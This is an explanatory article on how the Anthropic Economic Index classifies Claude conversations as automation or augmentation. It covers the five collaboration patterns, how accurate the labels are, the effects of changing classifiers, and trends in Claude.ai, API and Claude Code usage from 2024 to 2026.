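# Automation versus augmentation in the Anthropic Economic Index

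## The five patterns and how conversations are sorted into them

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude, the family of AI models that the US company Anthropic develops and sells. Anthropic launched it in February 2025 and has updated it several times since. Among other things, the reports estimate how often users hand a task to Claude, which Anthropic calls automation, and how often they work on it with Claude, which it calls augmentation. To produce these estimates, a Claude model, called the classifier, reads each conversation in a sample and assigns it one of five labels. Anthropic then adds the shares of conversations with two of the labels to get the automation share, and the shares with the other three to get the augmentation share.

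Automation narrowly passed augmentation in Anthropic's September 2025 report and fell behind it again in the next one. The classifier and the wording of the definitions also changed over this period, so interpreting these shifts requires knowing what the labels meant.

### Substitutes and complements

The vocabulary comes from labour economics. Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, records invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. A machine usually takes over some of these tasks and leaves the rest. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argued that automation substitutes for labour, as its makers generally intend, but also complements labour and raises output in ways that increase the demand for workers. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes the essay's summary: "tasks that cannot be substituted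 by automation are generally complemented by it." Once software records the invoices, the bookkeeper has more time to explain the accounts, and that part of the job becomes worth more. Autor expected computers to take over routine tasks that people can write down as rules, and to make workers' problem-solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, start from how an economy divides its tasks between capital and labour. Automation moves tasks to capital, which they call the displacement effect. In their model, this effect always reduces the share of income that goes to workers. The creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage works in the opposite direction, and they call this the reinstatement effect.

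In both accounts, workers benefit from tasks other than the automated one, either the remaining tasks in the job or tasks that did not exist before. Anthropic instead classifies each conversation as either automation or augmentation.

### Matching conversations to work

The first report is based on *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). The team used Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in aggregate, rather than working through the raw conversations by hand. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) had described the tool two months earlier. A model extracts attributes, or "facets", from each conversation, such as its topic or language. Clio then groups conversations with similar topics into clusters, and a model summarises each cluster, leaving out private details. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and a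 final model pass removes any summary that still contains private information. How private the output is remains in dispute (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026). On 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics the team knew in advance, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time. That test was about topics, so it gives little reassurance that a model can tell one style of collaboration from another.

Handa and colleagues matched chats to jobs using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Its 19,530 task statements were too many to fit in a prompt, so the team arranged them in a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 in the middle and the original tasks at the bottom. Claude sorted each chat by choosing a branch at each level. Human raters checked 150 of these assignments and accepted 95.3% at the top level, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the bottom.

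Before this sorting, a smaller model screened each conversation for whether it possibly involved an occupational task. This was a low bar, and the team estimates that 23% of the conversations that passed were not work. The team replies that most of these still resembled somebody's job, as planning a holiday resembles the work of a travel agent. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell were less satisfied. In *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors, they discussed one of the paper's own examples, in which a user complains that a game keeps crashing on a computer with eight gigabytes of memory. Clio classifies this as modifying software to suit new hardware, which is a programmer's task. Benzell objected that the user is plainly not a programmer, just somebody trying to play a video game.

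### The five labels

The O*NET match records what a conversation was about, and a separate facet, the collaboration pattern, records how the user went about the task.

Two patterns count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands Claude a whole task with minimal interaction, as in the paper's example, "Format this technical documentation in Markdown." In a feedback loop, Claude also does the task, but the user keeps coming back with results from outside the chat. In the paper's example, a user tries Claude's fix for an error in a Python script and returns to report a different error.

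The other three count as augmentation. In task iteration, the user and Claude refine an output together over several turns. For example, they draft a marketing strategy, and the user answers, "Good start, but can we add some concrete metrics?" In learning, the user wants an explanation rather than a finished task, as in "Can you explain how neural networks work?" In validation, users bring their own work for Claude to check or improve. In the paper's example, a user asks whether the logic is right in a database query they wrote to find duplicate customer records.

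Handa and colleagues published the labelling prompt in full, so it is possible to follow the procedure step by step.

1. The classifier receives the conversation and a one-line definition of each pattern. For the first report the classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic (2025) replaced with a newer model in its March update.
2. It has to concentrate on how the human structures requests and engages with the assistant.
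3. It writes two or three sentences of reasoning that cite specifics from the conversation.
4. It names one pattern. If several are present, the one that appears most frequently wins.
5. If it is unsure, or has too little context, it answers "None". The prompt adds that it should use this answer "liberally", because only some conversations will allow a judgement.

The classifier sorts conversations by the form of the exchange. Its instructions don't cover whether the user is at work or whether someone would otherwise have been paid to do the task. Each conversation counts once, so a request to reformat a page counts as much as an afternoon spent on a business plan. The prompt defines both feedback loop and task iteration as "iterative dialogue", so a conversation with a single user message can hardly be either. The same request is therefore classed as directive if the user accepts the first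 draft, but as task iteration if the user complains about the draft twice.

Suppose a manager pastes in meeting notes, asks for a summary to send to colleagues, and leaves with the result. That conversation is clearly directive. Now suppose a nurse asks how a class of blood-pressure drugs works, asks two follow-up questions about side effects, and then asks Claude to write a leaflet for patients. The nurse seeks understanding in three messages and hands over a task in only one, so the conversation is labeled learning. The statistics don't count the leaflet, although it may be the only part of the exchange that reaches anyone else.

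The border between feedback loop and task iteration is less clear. Suppose an analyst asks for a script that merges two spreadsheets, runs it, and pastes back an error message. Claude corrects the script, and the analyst pastes back a second error. After the next correction the script runs, but the analyst asks for a different date format and then a different column order. Two of these messages relayed errors (feedback loop, which counts as automation) and two refined the output (task iteration, which counts as augmentation). The prompt has no rule for ties beyond "None". One more message of either kind would decide the category, although the analyst would end up with much the same script.

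### The result of February 2025

For this part of the study, Handa and colleagues drew one million conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024. All came from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, which serve individuals. They excluded business customers, meaning the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who reaches Claude through the API (direct access from other software). The "over four million" conversations in the abstract include those used in the paper's other analyses, such as a robustness check on about 2.8 million. Fradkin and Benzell mistakenly took the four million figure as the sample for the automation split.

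Augmentation made up 57% of conversations and automation 43%. Anthropic (2025) gave the exact breakdown in the post that launched the index, and the paper describes which tasks were most common in each pattern.

| Pattern | Group | Share of conversations | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | 27.8% | Writing and other content, business emails, geometry problems |
| Feedback loop | Automation | 14.8% | Very largely coding and debugging |
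| Task iteration | Augmentation | 31.3% | Web page design, résumés, cover letters |
| Learning | Augmentation | 23.3% | General education, health questions, electronics projects |
| Validation | Augmentation | 2.8% | Nearly all translation |

The pattern of a conversation is closely tied to the kind of task. Feedback loops occur mostly in programming because code, unlike a cover letter, returns error messages. The automation share will therefore change with the mix of tasks in a sample, even if people keep using Claude the same way for each task.

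Translation appears in the validation row, though most people would expect users to simply hand it over, and Anthropic's March update found translators' tasks among the most directive. These findings are compatible because validation is such a small category that translation could fill it even if most translation requests were directive.

The five shares add up to 100%, so conversations that received "None" are not in the base. Handa and colleagues do not report how many there were. Given the instruction to use the label liberally, there may have been a good many, and the 57–43 split describes only the conversations that the classifier found clear enough to judge. (Anthropic's headline shares for September 2025, 49.1% and 47%, leave about 4% outside both groups, so the base seems to have changed.)

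### How accurate are the labels?

The paper's main evidence for the accuracy of its labels is a human check of 150 conversations, in which raters found that 136 (90.7%) had the best available label. Fradkin and Benzell thought 150 was a small number for a study of this size, though Fradkin expected the automatic labelling to do a pretty good job. The standard error is the square root of 0.907 × 0.093 / 150, or about 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 95%.

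That interval accounts only for sampling error. For privacy reasons, the 150 conversations came from those on which users had submitted feedback, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these probably differ from ordinary use. The raters also judged labels that Claude had already assigned. People tend to accept a plausible answer when they see one, so blind labelling might well have produced lower agreement. The 90.7% also combines all five patterns. If the checked conversations had the same mix as the main sample, only about four were labelled validation, too few to judge how accurate that label is.

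Mislabelling a conversation affects the automation share only if it moves the conversation between automation and augmentation. Confusing directive with feedback loop has no effect, because both count as automation. Errors that do cross between the groups partly cancel. In the worst case, if the 9.3% of labels that are wrong all crossed between the groups in the same direction, the true automation share would be near 33% or near 52%. The real distortion is probably far smaller, but it is still likely to exceed the main result's sampling error, which is a fraction of a percentage point with hundreds of thousands of conversations.

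### Does the grouping make sense?

Even if every label were correct, researchers would still have to decide which patterns count as automation and which as augmentation. Handa and colleagues note that users may edit Claude's answer outside the chat window, and Clio has no record of those edits. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for a complete memo and then reworks it. The conversation counts as automation, although the work as a whole was closer to augmentation. Handa and colleagues infer that the true augmentation share may be higher than 57%.

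It also makes a stronger concession, that automating simple tasks can enhance what people do when those tasks are part of a larger workflow under human direction. A directive conversation can therefore make the rest of a person's job more valuable, which is Autor's point about complements. The bookkeeper who hands over the invoices is automating by Anthropic's definition, and may be better off as a result.

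Feedback loop fits the automation group least well, because the user stays busy throughout, running code and reporting what happened. In an April study of software development, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that the pattern "differs qualitatively from traditional automation" because it needs the user's supervision and input, and wrote that the framework would probably need extending. There is still a reasonable case for counting it as automation, since in a pure feedback loop Claude does the skilled work of diagnosis and repair while the user relays information between Claude and the computer. Software that can run its own code could take over the user's part as well.

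Learning raises the opposite problem. Someone who asks how neural networks work comes away more capable, which is augmentation in the everyday sense. But explaining things is also a job, and Clio matches each conversation to the task Claude performs in it, so a question about digestion can end up under a medical occupation no matter who asked. The pattern label then describes the person asking, while the occupation label describes the professional whose kind of work Claude did. As a result, an occupation can look heavily augmented even when nobody in it took part in the conversations. In the March 2025 data, for example, librarians' tasks had the highest proportion of learning conversations, at about 56%. Some of those users may have been librarians, but it seems more likely that most were people with the sort of question a librarian answers.

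Fradkin compares this with repair videos on YouTube, which let people make repairs they once hired someone to make. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that many users are not professionals in the field they ask about, but leave the consequences for those professions outside the study's scope.

Task iteration is open to a similar objection. A client might tell a copywriter, "Good start, but can we add some concrete metrics?" If the client says this to Claude instead, the conversation counts as collaboration, even though the copywriter has lost the commission.

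Regrouping the patterns, without relabelling any conversations, can change the automation share more than labelling errors plausibly could. Counting feedback loop as augmentation would cut the share from 42.6% to 27.8%. Keeping feedback loop as automation and counting learning as automation too, on the grounds that it stands in for a tutor or an adviser, would raise the share to 65.9%.

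## March to September 2025: automation overtakes augmentation

In its second report, published on 27 March 2025, Anthropic again found that augmentation made up 57% of conversations. The sample was one million Claude.ai Free and Pro conversations from the 11 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Learning rose from about 23% to about 28%. Since the augmentation total did not change, task iteration and validation together must have fallen by about 5 points.

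Anthropic also stopped screening for occupational tasks, removing only the conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged, and replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the classifier. It wrote that the results were similar without the screen and that the newer model did better on its internal accuracy benchmarks, but either change could explain part of the rise in learning. People who use Claude outside work probably ask for explanations more often than people at work, and more of their conversations would enter the sample without the screen.

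The March report was also the first with a breakdown by occupation. Community and social service tasks, which include school counselling, were close to 75% augmentation. Production tasks and computer and mathematical tasks were nearer to an even split, and automation did not dominate in any broad category. Individual occupations varied more. Librarians' tasks involved many learning conversations, while translators' tasks were highly directive. Copywriters' tasks had the highest proportion of task iteration, at about 58%.

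### Coding in a chat window and with an agent

Computer and mathematical tasks made up about 40% of the March sample. Anthropic then studied programming separately, using 500,000 interactions from 6 to 13 April 2025. Half came from Claude Code, its coding agent, which can carry out a series of programming steps by itself. The other half came from Claude.ai, where a Claude model identified the conversations about coding.

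Automation made up 79% of conversations on Claude Code and 49% on Claude.ai. Both automation patterns were more common with the agent:

| Pattern | Claude Code | Claude.ai (coding only) |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| Feedback loop | 35.8% | 21.3% |

The higher figure for feedback loops is a little surprising, because an agent that runs its own code could be expected to rely less on its user to pass along error messages. Anthropic took the figure as a sign that people were still often involved, though it expected more capable agents to need less and less input.

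Anthropic also suggested that wider use of agents might increase automation. The 30-point gap between Claude Code and Claude.ai is weak evidence for this, because their users differ in other ways. Anthropic estimated that startups accounted for 33% of Claude Code conversations, nearly 20 points more than on Claude.ai. Programmers may also choose Claude Code for jobs they already want to hand over. To isolate the effect of the tool, a researcher would have to give similar programmers the same jobs and vary only the product.

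Anthropic also compared software conversations on Claude.ai with all others. Feedback loops were 18.3 percentage points more common in software conversations, while directive conversations, in which users hand over whole tasks, were 11.2 points less common. Automation was therefore about 7 points higher in software, but only because Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation.

### Directive conversations rise to 39%

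The third report, published in September 2025, was the first in which automation was more common than augmentation (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). In one million Free and Pro conversations on Claude.ai from 4 to 11 August, automation reached 49.1%, against 47% for augmentation.

The increase came from directive conversations, which rose from 27% in the first sample to 39%. Feedback loops must have fallen to about 10%, so automation as a whole rose by less than directive conversations did. If feedback loops are counted as augmentation instead, automation rises more steeply but does not overtake augmentation, because 39% is well below half.

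Programming changed in the same direction. Between the first sample and August, the share of tasks that created new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Appel and colleagues suggest that models had become more reliable, so users spent less time fixing code. Some people who debugged a lot may also have moved to Claude Code, whose sessions are not in the Claude.ai sample.

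Appel and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise in directive use. The first is that the models improved. If Claude gets a cover letter right on the first attempt, the user doesn't need a second draft, and a conversation that would have been task iteration becomes directive. The second is learning by doing, in which users find out which tasks they can safely hand over and how to describe them so that the first answer is usable.

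They argue that the two causes would affect workers differently. If automation rose because better models let Claude do more tasks alone, the people who do those tasks face a greater risk of displacement. If it rose because users became more skilled, employers should want the workers who adapt best and pay them more, while those who adapt less easily face disruption.

The August data cannot separate the two explanations, because Anthropic sampled conversations and did not follow the same people from one sample to the next. A test of learning by doing would compare new and experienced users of the same model in the same week. (Anthropic later examined learning curves with data from February 2026.) The explanations also overlap, because users learn to delegate partly by noticing that the model has improved. Appel and colleagues add a third possibility, that the user base had changed. If the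 people who joined between March and August liked to hand over whole tasks, the directive share would rise even if existing users' habits and the model stayed the same.

### The same conversations under two classifiers

The classifier had also changed again, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the March report to Claude Sonnet 4 for the August data. Appel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this complicates the comparison. When they ran the older classifier on the August conversations, they got 45% automation instead of 49%, but directive conversations still rose significantly. The rise appeared across a wide range of occupational categories, so they conclude that a change in task mix did not cause it.

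The check supports the claim that directive use grew, but it casts doubt on the claim that automation overtook augmentation. Automation made up 45% of conversations, and the other 55% were either augmentation or had no label. Automation could be the larger group only if more than 10% of conversations had no label, and under Sonnet 4 about 4% had none. If that share was similar under the older classifier, augmentation was still ahead in August, by roughly 51% to 45%.

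The footnote gives only the two totals, with no comparison against human raters, so it doesn't show whether the newer model classifies conversations more accurately, though it may well do so. A model can be more capable in general and still draw the line between "minimal interaction" and "collaboration" in a different place. Anthropic could also have run Sonnet 4 on the March conversations, which would have shown whether automation was already higher than 43% by the new standard.

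A difference of 4 points requires only one conversation in 25, on balance, to change sides. To see how easily this can happen, let *p* be the true automation share. Let *a* be the proportion of automation conversations that the classifier wrongly counts as augmentation, and *b* the proportion of augmentation conversations that it wrongly counts as automation. The measured automation share is then

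*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose that *p* is 45%, and take 9.3% as the error rate, the proportion of labels that human raters rejected in the first study.

- If the errors go both ways at the same rate, the measured share is 0.45 × 0.907 + 0.55 × 0.093, or about 46%.
- If the classifier only ever mistakes augmentation for automation, it is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.093, or about 50%.
- If it only ever mistakes automation for augmentation, it is 0.45 × 0.907, or about 41%.

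Errors in both directions nearly cancel when the true split is close to even, but errors in one direction can move the result by 4 or 5 points. Two classifiers could have similar accuracy and still disagree about which group is larger. The 9.3% figure is somewhat high for this comparison because it includes mix-ups between categories in the same group, and it comes from an older classifier. The example shows only that errors of a plausible size could produce the gap between the two models.

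The published descriptions of the patterns had changed too. In the first study, the user in a feedback loop mainly passed on feedback from the environment. In September, Appel and colleagues described users who "automate tasks and provide feedback to Claude as needed", which could also cover somebody asking for a second draft. If Anthropic loosened the classifier's instructions in the same way, some conversations previously classified as task iteration would have counted as automation. The effect is unlikely to have been large, since the feedback loop share fell.

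### Conversations without a label

Anthropic's first study left out conversations labelled "None" when calculating shares. The index's fourth report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), restated the first result with them included, as 56% augmentation and 41% automation, which leaves about 3% with neither. Multiplying the original figures by 0.97 gives the restated ones. It also turns the original directive share of 27.8% into 27%, the starting point Anthropic used in September. "None" was therefore rare in the first sample, despite the instruction to use it liberally.

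The March report seems to have left out "None" as well. Its task-level data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has columns for the five patterns and for "filtered", but not for "None". For example, the shares for the task of advising student organisations are 38.3% directive, 36.2% task iteration and 25.5% filtered, which add up to 100%. The August total includes "None", at 3.9%.

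| Claude.ai sample | Classifier | Automation | Augmentation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 December 2024, as first published | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.6% | 57.4% | Left out |
| The same, restated in January 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 56% | About 3% |
| 11 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 57% | Apparently left out |
| 4–11 August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 47% | 3.9% |
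| The same, older classifier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | Not given | Not given |

Comparing the 42.6% from the first study with the 49.1% from August therefore understates the rise. The rise is 6.5 points on these mixed bases, about 8 if both bases include "None", and 8.5 if both exclude it. Poleg excludes it in *AI at Work*, an online chart of the series, by dividing automation by automation plus augmentation. By that definition the August figure is 51.1%, a majority. The choice of base does not affect which group is larger, however, because removing the unlabelled conversations raises both shares in proportion.

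The fairest comparison available uses the older classifier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for both March and August. If about 3% of the March conversations were also "None", automation in March was close to 42% of the whole sample. In August it was 45% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the conversations and 49% when Sonnet 4 did. About 3 points of the 7-point rise would then come from a change in the conversations, and about 4 from the new classifier. Sampling error is negligible with a million conversations, so the 3 points are probably a real difference between the two periods, though a single week in August may not be typical of the summer.

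### Business use through the API

The September report was the first to cover the first-party API, through which businesses and developers build Claude into their own software. Appel and colleagues sampled one million transcripts from August 2025, drawn from customers who accounted for roughly half of API use. In this sample, 77% of transcripts were automation and 12% were augmentation. The remaining 11% or so were neither, a much larger proportion than on Claude.ai. Without them, the automation share would be about 87%. Automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of the tasks observed in API use, compared with 47% of tasks on Claude.ai.

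Part of the contrast reflects how businesses use an API. A program might send Claude a thousand invoices overnight and store the totals in a database, with nobody there to refine the results. Education and library tasks, which invite requests for explanation, also made up a smaller share of API use (3.6%) than of Claude.ai use (12.3%).

Another part of the gap probably comes from how Anthropic recorded the exchanges. On Claude.ai the unit is a whole conversation, but each API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. If a customer asks a shop's Claude-based assistant four questions in a row, the exchange could become four separate API records, each of which looks like a request and an answer. On Claude.ai it would be one conversation. The API format therefore favours directive, since task iteration and feedback loop need several turns. This means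 the 77% and the 49.1% are not directly comparable, and nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the gap would remain if Anthropic could join the API records up.

The 77% is a share of transcripts, not of companies, so a few customers with heavy automated traffic could produce it even if most companies used Claude in some other way. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) misquotes the figure, reporting that three-quarters of the companies working with Claude use it for "full task delegation".

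Appel and colleagues expect automation built into companies' systems to raise productivity more than individual use does, and think it may displace workers whose roles are easiest to automate. They also found that complex tasks need long inputs, and that the information required may be scattered around a firm or exist only in employees' heads. Workers who have that knowledge could become more valuable as companies automate the rest of the work.

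### Countries that use Claude more automate less

In the August sample from Claude.ai, countries with higher use per person had lower automation shares. Appel and colleagues measured use per person by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A value of 1 means that a country's use is in proportion to its working-age population. Israel had the highest value, at 7, while the United States had 3.62 and India had 0.27.

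Differences in task mix alone could produce such a pattern. More than half of use in India was coding, compared with about a third worldwide, and coding is more automated than most other tasks. Appel and colleagues therefore calculated the automation expected from each country's tasks. They multiplied each task's share of the country's use by the worldwide automation rate for that task and added the results.

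An example with two invented countries and two tasks shows how the calculation works. Suppose 60% of coding conversations and 30% of requests for explanation worldwide are automation. In country A, 60% of use is coding and 40% is explanation, so the expected automation share is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30, or 48%. In country B, the proportions are 30% and 70%, so the expected share is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30, or 39%. If the actual shares are 52% in A and 36% in B, the raw gap is 16 points. Task mix accounts for 9 of those points, and the other 7 reflect differences in how people in the two countries do the same tasks.

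With real data, Appel and colleagues used regressions instead of simple subtraction. They removed the part of each country's automation share that its expected share predicted, did the same for the usage index, and compared what was left. Among countries with the same expected share, each additional point on the index was associated with an automation share about 3.1 percentage points lower, on average. This relationship accounted for 39% of the remaining variation in automation share between countries (R² = 0.39). The regression included only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample.

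Appel and colleagues call the result somewhat counter-intuitive and say that more research is needed. They speculate that culture or economic conditions play a part, or that early adopters everywhere tend to delegate more and would make up a larger share of users in countries where few people use Claude. The adjustment may also be incomplete. A single O*NET task such as modifying software covers both a one-line fix and the redesign of a large program, and the mix may differ between countries. Unusual accounts can also affect the figures. In Utah, which had the second-highest use per person in the United States after Washington, DC, the team found signs of possible coordinated abuse and a directive share far above average, although their checks suggested that this activity did not drive the results.

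Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) described the finding as a contrast between wealthy countries, where people use Claude mainly to augment workers, and poorer ones, where they use it more for automation. It also reported the researchers' caution that it was too early to predict the effect on jobs. The regression was on use per person rather than income, though the two are closely correlated. Many of the people in the sample were also not at work.

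Automation rose between March and August 2025 as Anthropic's consumer base broadened, but countries with more use per person tend to have less automation. A low-use country will not necessarily move towards augmentation as more of its people start using Claude, because the models and products will also change.

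## November 2025 to June 2026: a partial reversal and new products

By November 2025, augmentation was ahead again on Claude.ai. In the January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) classified 52% of one million conversations from 13 to 20 November as augmentation and 45% as automation. Directive conversations fell from 39% to 32%. Since automation fell by only 4 points, feedback loops must have risen by about 3, to roughly 13%. The shift occurred in many kinds of work, and most of augmentation's gain came from task iteration, not learning. Anthropic still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation, because 45% is above the first sample's 41%, but says the August spike overstated its speed.

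Anthropic suggests that features it added in the autumn may have made people more collaborative. These were file creation, persistent memory and Skills, which let users customise workflows. Receiving a draft spreadsheet as a file, for example, could encourage collaboration by giving the user something concrete to revise. But the same features could also increase automation if the file is right the first time or a saved workflow makes corrections unnecessary. Anthropic does not compare people who used the features with people who didn't.

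Two changes in the measurement could also have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the classifier, and the sample now included the more expensive Max plan alongside Free and Pro. Anthropic describes the effects of changing classifiers as modest, but the previous change had moved the August figure by 4 points, as much as the whole fall from August to November. The report doesn't include a result for the November conversations under Sonnet 4. The August automation share was 45% when classified by the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if Sonnet 4.5 classifies conversations similarly, there was no reversal.

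API use changed little. About three-quarters of the API records in November were automation, against 77% in August, and 64% were directive.

### A separate measure of autonomy

The January report also introduced a 1-to-5 rating of AI autonomy, which measures how far users leave decisions to Claude. Anthropic illustrates how this differs from automation with the request "Translate this paragraph into French". The user hands over the whole task, so the conversation is directive, but the text largely determines the answer, leaving Claude little to decide. Conversely, someone might design a board game with Claude over twenty messages and let it choose the theme, rules and scoring, which would be task iteration, and therefore augmentation, with a good deal of autonomy.

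Anthropic added the measure to help forecast the pace of automation. The five patterns record whether a user delegates a task, but not how much control the user gives up. A business gives up much less control by delegating the sorting of its email than by delegating its pricing.

In the first results, API use was far more automated than Claude.ai use, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Their tasks were also longer. Claude estimated that a person working alone would need 3.1 hours for them, compared with 1.7 hours for API tasks. Much of the automation in the API may therefore consist of small, self-contained tasks.

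Claude also produces the autonomy ratings, and Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy" for them. It compared its new classifiers with a human researcher on a small set of Claude.ai conversations, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. Differences between large groups are probably more reliable than small changes over time. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) lists one such small change, a rise in the Claude.ai average from 3.38 in November to 3.41 in February.

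### Coding moves from chat to the API

The March report, *Learning curves*, covers 5 to 12 February 2026. On Claude.ai, augmentation rose slightly to 53% and automation fell slightly to 44%, according to Business Data Solutions. Anthropic (2026) attributes the change to small increases in validation and learning.

A one-point change means little here, because the mix of users had changed by more than that. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on holiday, and coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most were on break but by only 5 where term was under way. The sample week also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users.

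Anthropic reports that automation in the API "decreased sharply" while augmentation rose only slightly. It shows the fall in automation in an appendix chart but gives no figure in the main text. The shares of automation, augmentation and unlabelled records add up to 100%, so the unlabelled share must have grown by nearly as much as automation fell.

The most likely cause is Claude Code, a coding agent that had come to account for a large share of the sampled API traffic. If a programmer asks for a repair to a broken login page in the chat window, the whole exchange is one conversation and gets one label. For the same repair, Claude Code might search the project, edit a file, run the tests and edit again, splitting the work into smaller API calls. The classifier labels each sampled call separately, so a repair that takes thirty calls can enter the data thirty times.

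Some of those calls may contain only test output or the contents of a file. The original labelling prompt instructed the classifier to focus on how the human structures requests, and these records contain little human input. If the current prompt is similar, "None" would often be the right label. Anthropic does not offer this explanation, but it would account for why automation fell sharply while augmentation rose little.

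Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai, in relative terms. Having less coding on Claude.ai should lower automation there, because software conversations were about 7 percentage points more automated than the rest in Anthropic's 2025 data. But the effect is small. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. Replacing 6% of conversations with ones that are 7 points less automated lowers the overall automation share by about 0.4 points, a tenth of its fall after August.

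Migration has a much larger effect on any figure that combines the products. Take automation shares of 45% in chat and 75% in the API, and suppose that neither changes:

- If each product supplies half of the records, the pooled share is 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 75, or 60%.
- If the API supplies 70% of the records, it is 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 75, or 66%.

The pooled share rises by 6 points even though nobody using either product has started to delegate more. Splitting sessions into more calls would have the same effect, even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

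Anthropic reports the two shares separately, but outside researchers have combined the samples. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) measures occupational exposure using the data that Anthropic released in September 2025, with 50.5% of the 1.9 million queries from Claude.ai and 49.5% from the API. The weights are nearly equal because Anthropic drew about a million records from each product, so they don't reflect how much people used each one. The paper also puts automation at about 40% on Claude.ai and 70% in the API, while Appel and colleagues reported 49.1% and 77%. By the paper's calculation, automation on Claude.ai had hardly changed since the first study.

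### Longer-standing users delegate less

In the February data, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Business Data Solutions gives the shares:

| Pattern | Under six months | Six months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |

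Adding the first two rows gives an automation share of 49.8% for newer users and 41.5% for longer-standing ones. In 2025 Appel and colleagues suggested that people learn which tasks they can safely hand over, and that early adopters may be more inclined to delegate. Anthropic now says the February figures are evidence against the idea that automated use is more typical of experienced users.

They fit better with another of the 2025 explanations, that newcomers had raised the automation share. But newcomers alone probably couldn't have caused the whole rise. Automation rose by roughly 3 points between March and August 2025, after allowing for the change of classifier. With a gap of 8.3 points between the groups, newcomers' share of conversations would have had to grow by about 36 points to produce that rise, though the gap may have been wider then.

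The comparison is between different people at one point in time, so it can't show how anyone's habits change. Early adopters may always have preferred to iterate, and people who tried Claude a year ago and gave up are missing from the data. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It also found that longer-standing users had a higher success rate, as judged by Claude, by about 5 percentage points, or 3 when it compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. The table has no such adjustment, and longer-standing users bring different work, with 48.9% of their conversations being for their jobs, compared with 41.6% among newer users.

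Expertise in a subject is also different from how long someone has had an account. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people with more expertise in the field got more work out of Claude per instruction. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. A skilled programmer may therefore delegate a great deal in Claude Code and still work through a letter with Claude over several messages in the chat window.

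### The same outputs in different products

For the June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling. It also combined data from ordinary chat and Cowork, a newer product in which Claude carries out longer tasks over many steps. A new classifier identified what each conversation produced, such as a report, a recipe or an app, so Anthropic could compare how people made the same kind of thing in different products.

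Autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. The gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets, and autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

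Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, since the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet. A better model might explain part of the gap, because Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time of its March report, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

This is stronger evidence than the 2025 comparison of coding in the two products because it controls for the type of output and, separately, for the class of model. It doesn't control for differences between users. Someone who produces blog posts with a coding agent may have written a detailed brief beforehand, or may run a content business that needs many posts quickly. Such users would probably delegate more in a chat window too.

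### Heavy delegators are more optimistic

The June report also links Claude use to the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, launched in April. For each respondent, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions from mid-May to early June across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code. It dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people. It then calculated each person's automation share and compared it with their survey answers.

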